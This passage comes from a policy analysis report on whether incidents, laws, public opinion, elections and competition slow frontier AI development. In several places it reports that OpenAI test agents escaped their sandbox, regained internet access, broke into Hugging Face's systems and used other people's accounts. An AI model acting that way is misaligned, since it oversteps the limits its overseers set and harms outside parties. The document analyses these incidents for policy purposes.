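| Enforcement | State investigation and a private lawsuit, under older laws | Lawsuit on day 70 | Only begun |
| Change in company behaviour | OpenAI stopped some research work, then announced a pause in training | Almost at once, day 28 | Partly |

Companies changed their behaviour before any law forced them to. Voluntary changes are faster than legislation, but a company can reverse them at any time.

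The lack of a federal law by November is weak evidence that the loop has failed, since the 1938 drug law took eight months even though Congress had most of it ready. But the Hugging Face breach lacked some of what made earlier responses fast. It killed nobody, and no US agency had clear legal power to order the developer to stop, like the power the FAA has over airliners.

### What OpenAI stopped

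The strongest known restraint after the breach was one OpenAI placed on itself. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI immediately halted much of the work in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of projects involving its next model, Astra, were waiting for better security.

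Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks, and its policy committed it to pausing in that case. The breach clearly caused the immediate halt. Both the breach and the finding about Astra led to the two-week pause, and outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough.

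A two-week pause is about 4% of a year, and OpenAI still launched Astra in early September. The held training run may have caused a longer delay, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate. Other developers took smaller steps. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its existing guardrails made such a pause unnecessary. Both companies were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, but neither was stopping.

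### When a capability prompted action

The US government had moved faster a few months earlier, without a comparable accident. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Newsday reports that officials drafted an executive order, but President Trump cancelled the signing planned for May 21 because he feared the order would reduce America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on June 2. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the order directed officials to design a system in which developers voluntarily let the government examine certain models for 30 days before release.

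Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, removing both from the public market. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the voluntary system compulsory in practice. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Officials approved a wider release 12 days later. The government agreed on a review framework with the main developers in early August but decided not to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

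The export controls came about two months after Anthropic's announcement. Like the FAA in 2019, the Commerce Department could act without Congress, because it already controlled exports. Officials could also picture the harm before it happened, since a model that finds security flaws is an obvious threat to banks and power grids.

But the case is poor evidence that the government will restrain the next dangerous model. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, so concern about Mythos may not have been its only motive. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but its main complaint is hard to dismiss, because nobody outside the process can check whether officials apply the same standard to every company. The controls on Fable also did not last, and by November a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2,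 was publicly available.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, the response came from defenders rather than an AI developer or a government. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could install the fixes.

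TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

This was a balancing loop that took days instead of months. It limited the harm from AI without slowing AI down, and in one respect it strengthened the case for better models, because models had found the flaws. It also shows why a focusing event may never come. If defenders keep preventing disasters at the last moment, lawmakers will have fewer disasters to respond to, even if the margin of safety shrinks each time. As with the Year 2000 bug, the lack of a disaster does not prove that the rush to fix the flaws was necessary.

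### The rules that already exist

Four laws now apply to developers of the most capable models, or soon will.

| Law | Main duties | Timetable | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | Expert report after the veto of a stricter bill |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027, a year after signing | Foresight, then industry lobbying |
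| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Builds on the other state laws |
| EU, AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | In force since 2024, with duties phased in | Proposed in 2021, extended after ChatGPT |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach did not cause it. In 2024, the legislature had passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight of California's members of Congress called the risks "hypothetical", and Newsom vetoed the bill. The California State Senate says its successor, SB 53, drew on the recommendations of an expert working group.

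New York's law also became weaker before the governor signed it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only a version much closer to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the legislature had almost certainly passed it during its spring session, before the breach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

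The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, so a new product changed the law more than any accident did. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. Separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, citing missing technical standards and the burden on businesses.

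More frontier AI law has therefore come from foresight than from accidents. But foresight did little to overcome organised opposition, and the bills in both California and New York lost their most restrictive provisions. An accident might have kept them in. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

#### A law that accidents did help to pass

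Harm to individuals has led to faster legislation. Several families said chatbots had encouraged their teenage children to kill themselves. One 14-year-old, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024, and his mother sued the chatbot company that October. A California senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, and the governor signed it in October. The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

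The law came 20 months after the death and 12 months after the lawsuit. The victims were identifiable and the remedy was simple. The law changed how some companies run chatbots but did not limit how capable their models could become. Even when an accident leads to regulation, the regulation may restrain only the product involved.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has put almost as much effort into limiting state AI laws as into writing its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate draft of September 2026 would have overridden state AI laws in exchange for national rules.

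Such a deal could strengthen or weaken the restraint on developers. A national duty of care with a power to block models would be much stricter than anything in California. But a federal law that replaced the state laws but went largely unenforced would be worse than no federal law. Executive policy can also change quickly. Joe Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports.

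Existing state laws are similar enough that developers' usual objection, that 50 different sets of rules would be costly and confusing, is weak so far. It would become stronger if states set conflicting safety standards.

### China's plans

China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. These checks focus mainly on political content and have not stopped Chinese companies from building capable models.

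On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Later that month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents in the US may have had some influence. But China was regulating AI well before then, and the planned standards do not restrain AI development yet. If the plans become strict rules, they would weaken the argument that American caution only helps China.

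### What these rules slow down

None of the three state laws limits how much compute a developer may use, how capable its models may become or how far it may automate its own research. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "light-touch approach" that does not prescribe particular safety standards. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but they can choose their own methods.

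The penalties are small too. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and New York's maximum for a first violation is the same. At an annual revenue rate of $50 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion at that rate. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Of the four laws, only the EU's clearly provides this kind of emergency power, although a developer could still train and use the model elsewhere.

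California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Developers should not have to treat every bad test result as an emergency, but the exclusion makes much less sense when a test leads to a breach of another company's computers.

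The US review of new models before release has a similar gap, since it would not cover a model that a company never plans to release. On July 8, the day the government's clearance of GPT-5.6 became public, agents in OpenAI's internal tests regained access to the internet. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems, and the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI never planned to release.

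A developer can use a model to help build its successor while waiting for government approval to release it to customers. A 30-day review therefore delays revenue by a month but need not delay research. It might even speed up research slightly, if the developer uses the chips that would otherwise have served customers for research instead.

Disclosure rules could still slow development indirectly. Published safety frameworks give employees, journalists and courts a standard to hold a company to. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, so a promise in it to pause at a certain level of risk has some legal force. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that KQED cites, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

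Better information may also speed up a later response, as the FAA's knowledge of the 737 MAX did. An agency that had received two years of incident reports from AI developers would know better what to stop, if someone gave it the power to stop it.

### What incident counts can show

Counts of AI incidents are rising, but they are poor evidence of how much more dangerous AI has become. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from news stories, recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. These range from fake videos of politicians to accidents with self-driving cars, and few involve frontier models acting against instructions. In September 2026, by contrast, Lotz mentioned reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of agents misbehaving. Most of those were probably minor, and the two figures can't be meaningfully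 compared because they measure such different things.

An incident enters a public count only if someone notices it and then discloses it. Suppose developers have 200 incidents in a year, notice half of them and disclose a tenth of those. The public count is 10. If they have 200 again the next year but notice 80% and disclose half of those, the count rises eightfold to 80, even though the number of incidents is the same.

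After the breach in 2026, OpenAI searched its old records with better monitoring tools and found more cases of agents using other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems. Some of these incidents were older than the one that prompted the searches, so the burst of announcements in late summer probably made the problem seem more sudden than it was.

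The bias can also hide a real increase. When the breach became public, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, but KQED points out that other companies may have had failures they did not disclose. A company that looks carefully for failures and publishes what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. California's reporting system helps only partly, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes. Independent researchers may therefore not learn the true number of incidents even if the state does.

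Even a complete count of incidents would need to be compared with how much people use AI. If people use AI agents ten times as much and incidents triple, each use is 70% less likely to cause an incident, but there are still three times as many incidents. Lawmakers might reasonably care about the total while engineers care about the rate.

These problems make it hard to measure whether incidents lead to legislation. No one appears to have studied AI incidents the way Luca and colleagues studied mass shootings. Comparing states would be harder for AI, because most AI incidents happen online and affect every state at once. A researcher could instead follow every incident above a fixed level of harm, including those that received little attention, and record which ones legislators cited in bills and which of those bills passed. The current evidence comes from a few famous cases, so it is subject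 to selection bias.

### Early correction or mere attention

An optimist can argue that the loop is working sooner, and with less harm, than it did in other industries. In drugs and aviation, hundreds of people died before the rules changed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training and rebuilt its security, although nobody had been hurt. Defenders fixed PHP before any known mass attack, and the government restrained Mythos because of what it might do. If developers and officials respond to warnings this small, it may never take a disaster to make them act.

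On a pessimistic reading, nearly all of this was voluntary, temporary or secret. Congress held a hearing and produced several bills but no law. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, and its products stayed available throughout. The existing state laws would have existed anyway, and the one already in force did not apply. As after mass shootings, many bills have been introduced, but the rules have not become stricter.

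Companies have responded to incidents, and OpenAI's new monitoring and isolation probably make a repeat of this accident less likely. But these measures make development safer more than they slow it. So far the feedback loop has slowed AI development by weeks, and it depends on companies that lose customers and revenue whenever they slow down. An incident at a developer that does not want to pause would be a harder test. The EU could take that developer's model off its market, and a US administration might again use export controls, but no US law clearly lets a regulator order the company to stop training.

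## How public concern becomes political restraint

Congress passed no AI safety law before the elections of November 3, 2026, but on that day dozens of American towns voted to keep data centres out. Most of the residents were worried about electricity bills and land, but their votes also limit the supply of data centres, which every AI developer needs.

Concern is the worry people report to pollsters, salience is how much an issue affects their votes, and leverage is the power to block something. A worker who fears that AI will take her job is concerned. If she chooses a candidate for that reason, the issue is salient to her. She has leverage only if her vote, or the official she elects, can stop something an AI company wants to do. When a town votes directly on a data centre, salience hardly matters, because voters decide that question separately from other issues.

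### What people tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a national poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, and the poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Overall, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the US, and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast.

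*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation. Since 80% and 50% add up to 130%, at least roughly 30% of adults must have given both human control and innovation that rating. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, so the poll is weak evidence of how much progress people would give up for safety.

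People also worry about different things, and their worries lead to different demands.

| Worry | Typical demand | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Retraining, or a human required in certain roles | Use of AI at work, and so developers' revenue |
| Children | Age checks and rules for chatbots | Particular products |
| Bills and land | Bans on data centres, or an end to their tax breaks | The supply of computing capacity |
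| Loss of control or extinction | Compulsory testing, government approval or a pause | Training and release of the most capable models |

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. A law requiring a human in every cab would protect him without slowing AI research. A politician can therefore respond to much of the public's concern without restricting frontier developers.

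### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Worry about extinction got its biggest burst of attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

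Coxon's warning came from inside a leading developer, which made it harder to dismiss as ignorance or envy. It seems to have moved several senators, although their talks on a bill stalled within weeks. The warning's effect on the public is harder to judge. AP-NORC began its poll about two weeks after it, but there are no August answers to the same question to compare with the 64%, so the poll can't be used to tell whether Coxon changed anyone's mind.

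### Whether AI decided votes in the midterms

In October, hardly any voters called AI their main concern. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times* and Siena poll that let voters name any issue as the most important to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI ranked last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

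Exit polls gave a very different impression. In an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on similar exit polls.

Both sets of numbers can be right, because a voter can name only one most important issue but can call several issues major. The NBC question is better evidence that people care about AI than that AI changed their votes, since a voter who names AI as a reason for supporting the Democrat may have planned to support the Democrat anyway.

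Even so, 1% can matter. In a House race with 300,000 votes, 3,000 people who switch from one candidate to the other change the margin by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points. Brad Carson, who leads the safety-minded campaign network Public First, makes a similar argument about small groups of intense voters. The argument holds only if those voters are willing to switch candidates.

#### What candidates said

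Candidates behaved as if campaigning against the AI industry would win them votes. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics on which Democrats spent advertising money, ahead of crime. Some Republicans joined in, and a super PAC backed by President Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres.

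Most of these messages were about money. In Texas, the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico called for ending a sales tax exemption for data centres, which one research group expects to cost the state about $3.3 billion. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, tied data centres to the cost of living, as Ruddock (2026) describes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. An unusual advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at a *Newsweek* webinar that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control and were not angry about one particular thing AI had done.

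Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits part of the victory to voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's reading fits the evidence better, since the Democrats gained ground almost everywhere and voters had many other complaints. A researcher could test it by comparing the swing in counties with a planned data centre to the swing in similar counties without one.

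### How AI money works against limits

As AI companies rise in value, their founders and investors get richer, and some use that wealth to fund campaigns against regulation. Weaker rules then let the companies grow further. This reinforcing loop works against the balancing loop of public concern.

The AI industry's main vehicle for political spending in 2026 was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

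Leading the Future's network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. It spent the most in South Carolina's Senate race, where it put $4.8 million, according to press reports, into supporting Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

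The network did win in safe seats, but those wins are weak evidence of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading an overall win rate can be. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races, but only 18 of those races were competitive, and it won ten of them.

AI money also funded campaigns for limits. By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million in this election. Groups that want AI companies restrained spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that oppose strict rules spent $27.9 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, which supports binding rules for frontier developers. Growth in AI therefore funds campaigns both for and against limits.

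The safety-minded groups had better results, though it is hard to tell how much the groups contributed to those results. Public First backed candidates from both parties. Among the candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, so party mattered much more than Public First's support. Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned only against candidates. All 11 of their targets lost, counting Ohio's Republican senator Jon Husted twice. Most of the others were also Republicans, in a terrible year for their party. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat the national swing cannot easily explain.

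The industry's spending failed in the 2026 general election, but money can influence lawmakers without changing an election's result. They may avoid sponsoring a bill because they fear an expensive campaign against them. Lobbying had already helped weaken safety bills in California and New York. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's groups now.

That could change again, because the sums are tiny for the industry. The full $72.3 million is about half a day's sales for Anthropic. Leading the Future's network still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. It may also have learned from its defeats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs were already changing tactics in October because of a backlash in both parties.

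### Where voters can block something

Data centres are the clearest case of public leverage, because they need land, power and permission from local officials. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 local ballot measures in ten states on November 3. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Other tallies are slightly lower, such as CNBC's count of 41 measures, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

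In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put the decision on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but in November about 80% of voters still overturned the rezoning, without any action by Congress.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of the 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects. The measure did not mention data centres. In the 38 measures that did, the restrictive side averaged 76% of the vote, compared with 64% in the nine that didn't.

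Opposition to data centres extends beyond the places where residents organise a vote, though people there are probably angrier than most. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters in its exit polls opposed building data centres in their community.

#### Local reasons for a limit on compute

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that opponents of data centres mention energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. The organiser Matthew Rodriguez told Ruddock that people in rural Texas resented officials who claimed to have no money for schools while giving billions to data centres.

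None of these complaints is about what AI can do, and a town might object just as strongly to a data centre that only stored photographs. The votes still restrict compute, but these motives make local opposition an unreliable safety measure. If developers paid for their own power stations and cut their neighbours' bills, much of the resistance might disappear even as AI became more dangerous.

Opponents of data centres now have leverage in state politics as well as in towns. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the state's electricity regulator for the first time since 1996. The next governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for a pause in data centre construction. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms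 foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) lists Georgia, Texas and Ohio, which also elected a Democratic governor, among the hubs of data centre construction.

#### How much construction stops and how much moves

Many projects had already been cancelled before the election. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of US projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. These totals overstate the lost construction because many announced projects would never have gone ahead anyway, delayed projects may still open, and a developer that loses one site can often build on another.

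The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data centre capacity, Hashim reports. If moratoria stopped all of that 45% for a year and developers moved three-quarters of it elsewhere, about 11% of the year's new capacity would be lost. If developers could move only a quarter, the loss would be about 34%.

The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the same shares of the world's new capacity were not built, growth would fall to about 3.0-fold in the first case, and capacity would reach its expected level about three and a half weeks late. In the second case, growth would fall to about 2.5-fold, and the delay would be nearly three months. These delays are too high in one respect, because they treat all the world's construction as if it were in the US, but they would be too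 low if the moratoria lasted several years.

Scattered town bans probably move projects rather than stop them, because the next county may welcome them. Moving gets harder if Texas, Georgia and Ohio all restrict construction at once, since few other places have enough land and power ready. Developers are looking for other kinds of sites. A headline in The Information describes an Nvidia plan to convert old telephone buildings, and Elon Musk said after the election that data centres in space were looking appealing. Nobody seems to have traced where developers go after a town rejects them, which would give a much better estimate of how much the bans reduce construction.

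A chip shortage might also slow research less than it slows the growth of computing capacity. A developer with too few chips can keep its experiments running by serving fewer customers, although it would lose revenue.

### Whether concern grows with capability

In the longest series of comparable polls, public concern has not always risen as AI has improved, so this balancing loop may not get stronger as the technology becomes more powerful. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

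AI improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, but the share of people expressing concern hardly moved. The earlier jump came after ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do. Concern may therefore depend less on how capable AI is than on how visible it is in people's lives. Habituation, in which people stop reacting to something familiar, could also explain the plateau. It is also possible that people who were already worried became more worried, which the survey question would not measure.

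PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans' concern about AI's environmental effects grew over the previous year. Data centres were spreading at the time, so the increase fits the idea that people respond to what they can see.

Popular AI products are more likely to weaken support for limits on AI itself than to weaken opposition to local data centres. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may oppose a law that would make it worse, but can vote against a nearby data centre without losing anything, because the chatbot works just as well from a building in another state. A data centre's neighbours bear most of the nuisance but share its benefits with all its other users.

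Partisan division could also weaken the loop. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is developing too fast is already 22 points. Neither party has a clear lead on the issue yet, and 39% of adults trust neither to handle it well. But a poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Republicans could respond by adopting similar positions or by defending the industry. If they defend it, AI could become like gun control, where attention produces many bills and little restraint. Democrats may also split among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect this because the party's new members agree on little.

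### President Trump's shifting statements

In autumn 2026, President Trump's statements on AI changed much faster than federal policy did. On September 14, days after Coxon's resignation, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also resisted a slowdown because he thought China would benefit. On October 4, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

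Public concern may have contributed to this softer tone, since 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI and an election was close. His talks with China may also have contributed. But if he had mainly feared losing votes, he would probably have moved further towards regulation after his party's defeat. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He may have been rejecting international rules in particular. Still, the episode suggests that public concern can change a president's tone within weeks without changing what he is willing to sign.

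His signature matters because the new Congress probably couldn't override a veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Hashim expects a law requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models to pass in early 2027. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

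## Whether rival developers and governments can agree to slow down

AI developers fear falling behind one another, much as President Trump fears that the US will fall behind China. When one company releases a better model, its rivals risk losing customers, staff and investors, so they speed up. The first company then has to work faster to stay ahead. Competition is therefore a reinforcing loop, in which each side's advance makes it riskier for the other to wait.

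The gain of this loop depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose developer A speeds up by 10%, and each developer matches 60% of any speed-up by the other. B then speeds up by 6%, A by a further 3.6%, B by a further 2.2%, and so on. A ends up about 16% faster and B about 9%. If A instead slowed down by 10% and both kept reacting in proportion, they would end up slower by the same amounts. But B might instead use the opportunity to overtake A.

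Waiting looks even riskier if AI research might start to accelerate itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that a state could then turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first. A government may fear that if it fell three months behind, it would never catch up, whereas a company that far behind on an ordinary product can catch up with its next one.

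### When each side races whatever the other does

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 6 points, which stand for profit or security. If both race, they spend more and neither gains on the other, so each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1.

Racing also risks a catastrophe in which each side would lose 100 points. Both sides put the chance of this at 1% if one of them races and 2% if both do, so each side's expected loss is 1 point if one races and 2 points if both do. The table shows each side's points after subtracting this loss.

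| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| A races | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B slows down, A gets 7 points by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. They both race and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

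Now suppose both sides become more worried, and put the chance of catastrophe at 3% if one races and 6% if both do.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A now does better by slowing down if B does too, but still does better by racing if B races. This is an assurance game, in which each side would slow down if it were sure the other would. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk from a single racer passes 2%. Above 4%, each side does better by slowing down even if the other races.

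### Why each side still has to check the other

In the assurance game above, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the risk were 2.5% instead of 3%, A would need to be 75% sure that B will slow down. Greater danger makes cooperation easier, but A cannot see how high B thinks the risk is. If B thinks it is 1%, B still faces the prisoner's dilemma and will race.

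Checking compliance can help even in a prisoner's dilemma if both sides face the same choice every month. With the first table's payoffs, a side that secretly races gains one extra point a month until its rival notices. Once the rival races too, the cheater gets three points a month less than under the agreement, so one month of open racing cancels the gains from three months of cheating. Fast detection can therefore make an agreement stable, unless a few months of secret racing would give the cheater a permanent lead.

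Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors can't tell from outside whether the chips are serving customers or training a new model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends preparing verification tools before anyone signs an agreement. It also suggests more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, with ways to pause that work.

Amodei wants every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has started working with some of these evaluators. They could catch violations that satellite images would not show. This would be much harder between rival governments, because an inspector who can check how a model is trained may also be able to steal the method.

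### Limits that developers set themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for crossing it. Anthropic must observe or expect capability gains in its models at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to extra compute or other inputs.

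In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it, based on METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration. She may well be right, but METR compared the recent pace with an earlier trend, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. For example, if Anthropic's earlier progress averaged 10 index points a year but included a sustained period at 12, a pace of 20 would be double the average but only 1.67 times the fastest sustained rate.

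A self-imposed limit like Anthropic's gives rivals little assurance, because the company judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its policy has also moved away from firm promises to stop, so crossing the threshold seems more likely to lead to further reports and reviews than to a halt.

#### Waiting before using a new model for research

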